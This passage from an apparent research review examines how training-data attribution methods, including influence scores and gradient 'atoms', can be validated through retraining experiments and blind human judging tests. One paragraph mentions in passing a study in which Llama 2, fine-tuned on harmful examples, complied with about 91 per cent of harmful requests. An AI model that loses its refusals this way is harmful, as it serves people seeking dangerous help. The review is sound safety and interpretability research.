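Later work confirms the result but finds that the dominant directions affect stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) found that networks trained without these directions from the start often became unstable at larger step sizes. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of the update separately and concluded that the dominant part mainly governs stability, while the rest drives progress. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training fails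 when restricted to the "bulk", its term for the directions in which a small change to the starting weights passes through training almost unchanged. This does not contradict Song and colleagues, who use "bulk" for everything outside the dominant subspace.

### Removing an atom from the updates

Gradient Atoms keeps only the leading curvature directions in each module, and POLCA also chooses its directions by curvature. Both methods could therefore concentrate on directions that matter more for stability than for learning. The risk is probably smaller for Gradient Atoms, because it keeps 6,800 directions, far more than the ten or so in the image classifiers, and many of them may contribute to learning. To measure how much of the learning these directions account for, one could fine-tune the model twice, once with updates restricted to the 6,800 directions and once with those directions removed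 from the updates.

This experiment assumes that the directions are stable enough to remove. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) questions a similar assumption behind GaLore, a training method that saves memory by keeping only the leading directions of each weight matrix's gradient and recomputing them at intervals. Thomas split a batch in half at a single step of a Pythia model and found the leading 128 directions for each half. The distance between the two sets was 73 per cent of the maximum possible. For sets computed a full interval apart, it was 74 per cent, so most of the apparent change over time came from the choice of examples.

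Only about 39 of the 128 directions appeared in both halves. Larger batches would not fix this, because the weaker directions also contain real signal, spread so evenly that no clear cutoff separates the leading 128 from the rest. The figure of 39 may not apply to Rosser's method, because Thomas excludes LoRA from these claims and the leading directions of a gradient differ from those of the curvature. But the check would be easy to repeat for that method by computing the 50 directions per module from each half of the documents and removing only those that both halves share.

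To test a single atom, researchers could fine-tune the model again and subtract from each update the part that lies along that atom. For example, if the update is (0.05, 0) and the atom is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.03, and subtracting 0.03 times the atom leaves (0.032, −0.024). If accuracy on sums still improved as much as usual, the improvement would not depend on the arithmetic atom.

The atom could still have contributed to the original run, because a network with millions of weights can lower the same loss in many ways. Another difficulty is that Rosser computed the atoms at the end of fine-tuning, and the relevant directions may have been different at the start. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by recomputing the dominant subspace at every step.

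### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without certain sentences. To find all the sentences with a given construction, they used a parser, a program that labels the grammar of a sentence. To isolate a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they collected every sentence that mentioned both places, as well as sentences that mentioned only one, if that name was not too common.

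They tested the full and filtered models on sets of sentences that differed in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For each item that only the full model got right, they ranked about five million training sentences by how much more influence they had on the correct version than on the incorrect one:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-)$$

Here $z$ is a training sentence, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the correct and incorrect versions. If influence scores work as intended, most of the top-ranked sentences should be ones removed from the filtered model's training data.

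The removal worked well for most of the grammar. In the largest model, filtering lowered accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Facts were much harder to remove. Accuracy fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent in the models trained on a general collection of texts, and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent in those trained on Wikipedia.

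The filtered model both lost and gained many facts, so the net fall was small. On Wikipedia, 261 facts counted as learned by the full model but not by the filtered one. The net fall of 3.2 points among 3,221 facts is about 103 facts, so the filtered model must have gained roughly 158, even though the researchers had removed the sentences supporting them. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For instance, a model that has never read about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But chance differences between two training runs could also produce gains and losses, in which case some of the 261 facts did not depend on the removed sentences.

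### What the influence scores found

Each result below is the share of the top ten sentences that had the property in question. The results come from the largest grammar model and the two fact models, with the best of three influence methods used in each case.

| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | At most 51% | About the same |
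| Words such as "anymore" | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general collection | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

Influence scores contain information about what the model learned from. Even the weaker scores are well above chance. If 50 sentences out of five million support a fact, ten sentences picked at random would include one of them about once in 10,000 tries. In most cases, influence scores also ranked sentences with the property higher on average than other sentences.

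For reflexives, however, the influence scores reached only 30 per cent, while BM25 got a perfect result. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model or its training. The two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so BM25 presumably had to do little more than find sentences with the right word. The success of such a simple method shows that the test was easy, which makes the influence scores' poor result harder to excuse.

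The comparison was less fair to keyword search when it tested facts. If the two versions are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the difference between their keyword scores depends only on the countries, so sentences that also mention Paris don't rank any higher. Keyword search did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by their scores for the correct version alone.

The percentages probably understate how often influence scores found something useful, because many of the other sentences contained part of the property, such as a negation without a word like "anymore". But the researchers did not test this by removing the partly relevant sentences and retraining the model. If an auditor asks which documents taught the model a rule, a "partly relevant" document could contain part of the rule or only a familiar word.

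When the top ten contained the right construction, the researchers also checked whether it used the same word as the test sentence, which bears on whether the scores reflect a rule at all. For words that need a negation, about 30 per cent of the matches used a different one, so a sentence with "ever" might support one with "at all". For reflexives and word order in questions, the average was below 3 per cent. A name such as "reflexive pronouns" would therefore be broader than the rankings justify, since nearly all the matches for "himself" could simply be sentences with "himself".

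The researchers also had an advantage that an auditor would lack, because they knew both the correct sentence and a nearly identical wrong one. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right ones. Plain gradient similarity, with no correction for curvature, was the weakest of the three methods and is the closest to Rosser's coherence score.

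### Noise between training runs

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model for each combination of condition and amount of data. The full and filtered models started from the same weights but read their sentences in independently chosen orders, which may explain part of the difference between them. In the smallest models, filtering out reflexives raised accuracy on reflexives by 3.6 points. Repeated runs would show how often such a rise happens by chance.

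Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. For each image in the training set, they trained small image classifiers with and without that image, ten times each, and took the last five checkpoints from every run. They then tested, for every pair of training and test images, whether the effect of removing the training image could be distinguished from the variation between runs.

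| Training images | Average p-value when runs differ in data order | Average p-value when runs differ in starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | 0.025 | 0.331 |
| 500 photographs | 0.487 | 0.692 |

If removing an image had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average about 0.5. So for the photographs, the typical effect of one image could not be distinguished from noise, even though each was one of only 500. A document in a pretraining set of millions would normally have a far smaller effect. Nguyen and colleagues found pairs with a consistent effect in every experiment, but they were rare. They recommend trusting influence estimates only for these pairs.

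In a 2024 critique, Li and colleagues found that influence scores often failed to pick examples from the right category, and they proposed three reasons. The best supported is that training rarely reaches the minimum that the influence formula assumes. As fine-tuning went on, the accuracy of the influence methods stayed low and unstable, while comparing internal representations kept working.

Li and colleagues' second explanation is the small constant that researchers add to every curvature. They argue that in large models this constant makes the correction for curvature almost the same in every direction, so the formula reduces to comparing gradients. This holds where curvature is low. With a constant of 0.1, a flat direction gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, but a direction with a curvature of 10 gets 1/10.1, or about 0.1. The correction therefore still gives the few steep directions about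 a hundredth of the weight of flat ones, and gradients tend to be largest in those steep directions.

The third, more fundamental reason is that influence scores estimate how the weights would change, which Li and colleagues argue may not reflect how behaviour would change. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless examples and on harmful ones, and both versions ended up a distance of 0.13 from the original. The version trained on harmless examples still refused more than 99 per cent of harmful requests, while the other complied with about 91 per cent. But this result compares only the lengths of the two changes, and an influence score also depends on direction. Two changes of equal length can have opposite effects on the same answer.

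### Removing whole groups

Sindlinger and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 on retraining noise and group effects as evidence against removing single documents. Both problems are reasons to remove a whole group of documents and average over several training runs.

Suppose removing one document raises the loss on a question by 0.001, and the loss varies by 0.02 between otherwise identical runs. The difference between two runs then has a typical error of about 0.028, or 28 times the effect. Reducing the error to half the effect would take about 3,200 pairs of runs. If the effects of 124 similar documents add up, removing them all raises the loss by 0.124, more than four times the error from a single pair.

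The effects of removing documents individually may not sum to the effect of removing them together, which is another reason to remove groups. When 124 documents all teach the same thing, a model trained without one of them may lose nothing, because it can still learn from the other 123. Removing documents one at a time would then suggest that none matters. Removing all 124 would show their combined contribution, which is closer to what Rosser means by a direction that many documents share.

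To test the arithmetic atom, researchers could fine-tune the model ten times without the atom's 124 documents and ten times without 124 randomly chosen documents with answers of similar length. They would then compare accuracy on new sums, and on grammar and trivia to see whether the loss is specific to arithmetic. A third set of runs, without 124 documents chosen by a keyword search for sums, would show whether using gradients adds anything to searching the text.

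If accuracy on sums stayed the same in all three sets of runs, the most likely explanation would be that the model could already add and fine-tuning taught it little or no arithmetic. The atom might still be a real and stable pattern, and might even steer the model, but "training taught the model to add" would be the wrong description of it. If accuracy fell only when the atom's documents were missing, that would be much stronger evidence that the model learned from them than a coherence score is, though the model might have learned only the answer format.

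## Whether human judges can recognise and apply the categories

Researchers need judges who had no part in choosing the name "simple arithmetic" to find out whether it correctly describes what the arithmetic atom's documents have in common, and whether anyone except the namer can tell which documents it covers. Retraining without those documents could show that the model learned something from them, but it would not answer either question about the name.

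The namer's own reading is weak evidence because people can find a theme in almost any set of documents. Suppose someone reads 20 documents picked at random and considers 200 possible descriptions, each of which fits 40 per cent of all documents. Any one description has a 0.65 per cent chance of fitting at least 14 of the 20. But if the descriptions are independent, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one of them does. The reader then has a name that fits most of the group, even though the documents were picked at random. Real descriptions overlap, which lowers this chance, but readers also raise it by inventing descriptions to suit the documents.

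None of the work on gradient groups by Michaud, Rosser, Sridharan, Skierś and their colleagues is a blind human study of the categories. But researchers in other areas have run suitable tests, and four of those tests would transfer easily.

| Test | What the judge does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Finds the one document in six that does not belong | 17% |
| Sorting | Reads a name and decides which new documents it covers | 50%, if half of them belong |
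| Prediction | Uses an explanation to predict what the model will do | 50%, if two outcomes are equally common |
| Teaching | Studies examples, then applies the category to new ones | Depends on the task |

### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intruder test for topic models. A topic model goes through a collection of texts and produces "topics", each of which gives high probability to words that tend to occur together. Researchers had generally assumed that people would find these topics meaningful. To test this, Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words from a topic, added one word from elsewhere and asked people which of the six did not belong. Given "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", most people pick "apple". If the five original words have little in common, people choose more or less at random.

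The intruder was a word that was unlikely in the topic but common in another, so that people could not pick it out by its rarity alone. Eight paid workers judged each set. One topic from a collection of newspaper articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers rejected "taxis", although the model had assigned it to the topic.

The researchers compared three kinds of topic model. The kind that usually best predicted the words in new documents produced the topics that people found least coherent. Topics also seemed to become less useful to people as the models divided the texts more finely. Both results matter for Gradient Atoms, which ranks its atoms by an automatic coherence score and splits 5,000 documents into 500 atoms. A high score can't replace a test with people, because nobody knows how closely the score matches people's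 judgements.

For gradient groups, each set would contain five documents from one atom and one that does not use it. A judge who guesses is right one time in six. The probability of getting at least 8 out of 20 sets right by guessing is

$$P(X\ge 8)=\sum_{k=8}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{20-k}\approx 0.011$$

So 8 correct answers would be good evidence that the judge can do better than guessing, but it would still be a poor score. A judge who recognised the intruder in only 28 per cent of the sets and guessed in the rest would, on average, get 40 per cent right.

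The calculation also requires 20 independent trials. If eight judges look at the same six documents, and only the intruder has a spelling mistake, all eight may choose it for that reason. The 20 sets should therefore contain different documents, and the intruder should match the others in length and answer format. Otherwise judges could pick out an essay from five one-word answers without thinking about arithmetic. Chang and colleagues showed workers the "correct" answer after each choice to keep them interested, and found in small experiments that this did not bias the results. With gradient groups it would be safer to leave this out, because judges might learn the categories as they go.

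Chang and colleagues also showed people the title and opening of a document with four topics and asked them to pick the one that the model had not assigned to it. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The task was easy for an article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but hard for one called "Book", because it covered history, science and commerce. Judges could do the same with one of Rosser's documents, given the names of three atoms that it uses and one that it does not. This test would reveal overlapping names such as "Short factual Q&A" and "General knowledge Q&A", because the judges would have little chance of knowing which one to reject.

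### Sorting new documents by name

In the basic intruder test, judges never see the name, so the test measures only whether the group looks coherent. In a sorting test, judges see the name and a mixture of documents from inside and outside the group. The documents must exclude the 20 that the namer read and should include some that use the atom weakly.

If two judges agree on most documents, part of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

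$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of documents on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the judges agree on 75 out of 100 documents and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

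The correction for chance is larger when most documents clearly don't belong. Suppose each judge says no to 90 out of 100 documents. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so if they actually agree on 88, kappa is only 0.33.

Researchers should calculate kappa between each judge and the atom's actual membership, as well as between the two judges, because judges can agree with each other and both be wrong. For example, both might include word problems under "simple arithmetic" when the atom does not. The name then has a clear meaning, but it does not match the group.

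*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated version of the sorting test. The method divides a collection of texts into groups and writes a short description of each group, such as "has a topic of sports". A language model then checks which texts fit each description, and the researchers compare the result with known categories, using an F1 score to measure the match.

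| Known category | Description found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Sports | 0.98 |
| Building | Historical buildings | 0.92 |
| Plant | A specific species of plant or animal | 0.68 |
| Animal | A specific species of plant or animal | 0.65 |
| Book | Literary works | 0.64 |
| Artist | Music | 0.37 |

"Sports" scores much higher as a name for "athlete" than "literary works" does for "book", even though "sports" and "athlete" differ in meaning. This is probably because nearly all the sports texts in this collection are about athletes. Judges can therefore use a name to sort one dataset almost perfectly and fail with the same name on another that contains, say, articles about stadiums. "Simple arithmetic" might work well for Rosser's 5,000 documents only because they contain few other short questions about numbers. Judges should also sort documents from a different source, after the researchers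 have computed which of those documents use the atom.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

The scores for plants and animals show the effect of a name that is too broad. Each category makes up about 7 per cent of the texts, and their shared description covers 14 per cent. Using that description to select animal texts would find all of them, but half of the texts selected would be plant texts. This gives an F1 of 0.67, close to the reported scores for both categories.

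*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) studies which scores can detect such mistakes. People often explain a neuron by describing the inputs that activate it most, then check the description by asking others whether it fits those inputs. The paper gives the example of a neuron that responds to dogs and cats but not to bears, monkeys or flamingos. If people see only the pictures of dogs and cats, "animal" fits as well as "pet". They would have to see the other pictures to notice that "animal" is too broad.

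The same problem affects any name someone gives an atom after reading its 20 strongest documents. The table below shows how four names for the 124 documents in the arithmetic atom would score. Recall is the share of those 124 documents that the name fits. Precision is the share of the documents the name fits that are among the 124. Accuracy is the share of all 5,000 documents that the name sorts correctly.

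| What the name fits | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 124 documents | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| The 124 and another 124 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 97.5% |
| Half of the 124 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 98.8% |
| Nothing | 0% | None | 0 | 97.5% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a name that fits no items scores as well as one that fits every item in the group and an equal number outside it.

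Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. They took neurons in image and language models, with labels for the concept that best described each one. In the missing-label test, they removed half of the labels at random to imitate a name that is too narrow. In the extra-label test, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, to imitate a name that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests, so they counted how often each of 18 scores fell by more than a tiny amount.

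| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 scores, including F1 and correlation, passed both tests. Correlation was the best at picking the right concept for neurons whose function the researchers knew. They stress that a score must pass both tests to be good, but that passing is not enough.

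The result for balanced accuracy shows that a judge can score almost perfectly on the sorting test with a name that covers twice as many documents as it should. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that a judge sorts correctly. It equals the overall share sorted correctly when a test has equal numbers of each. Suppose a judge applies the second name in the table, which fits 124 documents too many. Those 124 are only 2.5 per cent of the 4,876 non-members, so in a test with 100 members and 100 random non-members, the judge would make two or three mistakes and score about 98.7 per cent.

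Researchers can find such mistakes by choosing non-members that closely resemble members. For the arithmetic atom, these could be word problems, unit conversions and trivia questions with numerical answers, none of which use the atom. Alternatively, the judges could sort a much larger random sample, from which researchers could estimate how many documents in the whole dataset the name would fit.

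Vague names would do worst in such a test. Suppose "Concise direct answers (mixed tasks)" fits 2,000 documents, including all 144 that use the atom it describes. Anyone who read only those 144 would find no fault with the name, but its precision would be 7 per cent and its F1 score 0.13, because most of the documents it fits don't use the atom.

### Predicting what the model will do

A name can describe a group of documents perfectly and still give no useful information about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. They used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME, which lists the words or facts that most affected a prediction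 and gives each a weight.

In the forward test, people predicted the model's output for new inputs. They first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then made their predictions. Next they saw the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

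Hase and Bansal never explained the inputs for which people had to predict the model's output, because some explanations give that output away. The models were wrong on half of the inputs, so people couldn't succeed just by giving the right answer. Everyone also had to make a prediction for every input, so an explanation couldn't look good just because people used it only on easy cases.

Thirty-two students gave 2,166 responses. Before they saw any explanations, they were right 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. Guessing would give 50 per cent on either task. A score of 70 per cent on incomes after the explanations would therefore be well above chance but show no benefit from the explanations.

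LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and showing the most similar known example as an explanation raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. Even these two are uncertain, because they were the best results among ten comparisons by type of data and ten by type of test, respectively. Their p-values were 0.014 and 0.032, and neither would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a similar failure with explanations for a model that answers questions about pictures, although it also cites a study in which some explanations were useful.

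The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a modest link is possible. Still, asking people whether "simple arithmetic" seems like a good explanation would be a poor substitute for testing how well they can use it.

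One item that students found hard shows why an explanation can fail. The model had rated "A bittersweet film" as positive, and one explanation gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The edited review began "A teary film", so the explanation no longer applied and the students had to work out the model's rating without it. A name for a gradient group has the same weakness if it describes the group's members but gives no idea of what the model does outside the group.

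A prediction test for gradient groups could use the retraining experiments. Researchers would fine-tune the model with and without an atom's documents, several times each, and collect questions on which the two versions consistently differ and an equal number on which they do not. Judges would see the atom's name and predict which questions are affected by removing the documents. If the name is "simple arithmetic", they should expect the model to do worse on 38 + 47 and no worse on the capital of Peru. If a second set of judges did just as well with names shuffled between atoms, the names would not be helping.

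### Learning a category from examples

Some categories may be real and useful but hard to put into words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did not name the concepts they studied. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human, by finding directions in its internal activity linked to particular plans. They kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games, then tried to teach these to four grandmasters.

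Each grandmaster first attempted four chess puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and gave them new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

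All four improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are based on 12 puzzles in each round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

Lucky guessing is a minor concern, because a chess position often has about 30 legal moves and a random pick would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The bigger weakness is that nobody solved both rounds without the teaching. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, for instance that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles. The researchers could also have swapped the two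 sets of puzzles for half the players.

One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle for the same concept afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which the researchers attributed to overthinking. A test that records only the final answer may therefore underestimate what people have learned.

For gradient groups, judges could study ten documents that use an atom and ten similar ones that do not, without seeing its name, and then sort new documents. Comparing the results with those of the sorting test would help to explain why judges fail. If people can learn the category from examples but can't apply it from its name, the group is recognisable and needs a better name. If they can't learn it from examples either, a better name is unlikely to help, although they may need more examples.

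### Blind comparison groups

Guessing is too weak a baseline for human judges, for the same reason that random numbers are too weak a baseline in a statistical test of gradients. Any procedure that picks similar documents will produce groups that people can recognise to some extent. Heap and colleagues found that a language model could often describe features from a randomised network about as accurately as those from a trained one. Judges might well do the same with groups from random directions in gradient space, because the documents that overlap most with such a direction may share a format or some wording.

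The judges should see groups from the gradients, groups from random directions that match the gradients' overall spread, and groups from text embeddings, without knowing which is which. Every group should have the same number of documents, and the presentation order should be random. The person naming the groups must not know where they came from either, because someone who expects the gradient groups to be meaningful may spend longer on them and find better names.

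Suppose there are 20 groups of each kind, and judges find the intruder in 70 per cent of the gradient groups, 55 per cent of the random-direction groups and 80 per cent of the text groups. All three scores are far above the 17 per cent expected from guessing, so the evidence for the gradients is their 15-point lead over the random directions. If the scores of individual groups have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two kinds has a standard error of about 6 points, so a 15-point lead is probably not due to chance. Recruiting more judges would make each group's score more precise but would not make up for having too few groups.

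The higher score of the text groups would not count against the gradient groups, because people should find groups based on subject matter easy to recognise. But it would mean that readability can't be the reason for using gradients. To show that the gradients contribute something, researchers could build the sorting test from documents with similar text embeddings, where half the documents use the atom. If judges can still sort them by the atom's name, the name captures a difference that the text groups missed.

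### Who should judge

People who built an explanation are poor judges of whether others can understand it. *InterroLang* (2023), a study of explanations given through dialogue, asked six people to predict a model's output, and four of them had co-written the paper. Their predictions could be checked against the actual output, but they knew the explanations much better than an ordinary user would.

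Which outsiders should act as judges depends on the category. Anyone who went to school can sort sums, but Rosser's atoms also include several kinds of code. If people who have never programmed can't tell these apart, the failure may be due more to their inexperience than to the names. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their texts because early tests had required too much general knowledge. Hase and Bansal recruited students with some training in computing or statistics and screened out two who had not understood the task. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a set of course notes on testing explanations with people, describes the usual trade-off between experts, who give more relevant answers, and lay people, whom researchers can afford to recruit in larger numbers.

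The most relevant judges of an explanation of training are the people who would act on it. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten people who build or use machine-learning systems, half of them in healthcare. None of them used data attribution methods, which trace a model's behaviour to its training data. One developer thought a single example from a large dataset was unlikely to be informative and would have preferred information about a whole collection. A doctor said there would hardly be time to look at explanations even if they were available.

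The researchers then surveyed 31 model developers, as Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. The developers generally preferred attributing behaviour to groups of training examples over single ones, and they wanted stable results. This is encouraging for methods like Gradient Atoms, which produce groups. But in both the interviews and the survey, the researchers asked people what they need and didn't test whether they understand the output of any method. The interviewees also came from the researchers' own network.

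### Language models as judges

If a person takes ten seconds to decide whether a name fits a document, checking the 50 named atoms against all 5,000 documents would take almost 700 hours. A language model could do it much faster. With a judgement for every document, researchers could measure precision directly, without choosing non-members by hand.

Zhong and colleagues used a language model to apply their descriptions, and Ruis and colleagues used one to label influential documents, but neither result shows that people would make the same decisions. Zhong and colleagues compared the model's choices with existing topic labels, which is a reasonable check for "sports", but a category newly found in gradients has no existing labels. Researchers could have people sort a few hundred of the same documents and calculate kappa between them and the model separately for each atom, since people and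 the model may agree on grammar editing but not on "Mixed technical". The sample should include many documents on which the model's answer is uncertain, because any judge is likely to do well on the easy ones.

Prediction tests have a further problem. Language models that stand in for people can bypass the explanations (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026). If the task is to predict how a fine-tuned model will answer 38 + 47, another language model can work out the sum and predict 85 without using the explanation. Its high score would then be no evidence for the name "simple arithmetic". To check for this, researchers can repeat the test with no explanation and with the explanation of a different atom. Only an improvement over both scores can count as evidence for the explanation.

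A language model may be able to use an explanation that people find baffling, perhaps because it was trained on far more text about neural networks than they have read. A judge from the same family as the model under study may also share its tendencies. Language models are therefore most useful for screening hundreds of category names and rejecting the vague ones, so that people can test the rest.

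### What judges cannot see

A successful sorting test would settle what most of Rosser's names mean, but it would settle less for names that refer to a procedure, because judges see a document's text and not how the model handles it. A person can answer "What is 7 × 8?" by adding eight sevens or by remembering 56, and most judges would put the question under "arithmetic" without asking which. If 95 per cent of judges agree, they have shown that the name fits the examples, but adding more judges won't help to show whether the model calculates the answer or remembers it.

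Judges could do somewhat better with the crossed design of adding and copying problems, in which topic and answer format don't reveal the procedure. If people sort those documents into the same groups as the gradients do, "adding" becomes a better name for a group than "numerical answers". But the judges would be recognising what a person has to do to solve the problem, which may differ from what the model does.

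Prediction tests are a better check on which procedure the model uses, if the explanation makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. Judges who are told that the model learned to add should expect it to do about as well on new sums as on similar ones from its training data, while those told that it memorised answers should expect it to fail on many of the new ones. The model's answers would then favour one explanation over the other. But if two explanations describe different methods of addition that give the same answer to every sum, they lead to the same predictions, and researchers have to examine the computation inside the model to find out which is right.
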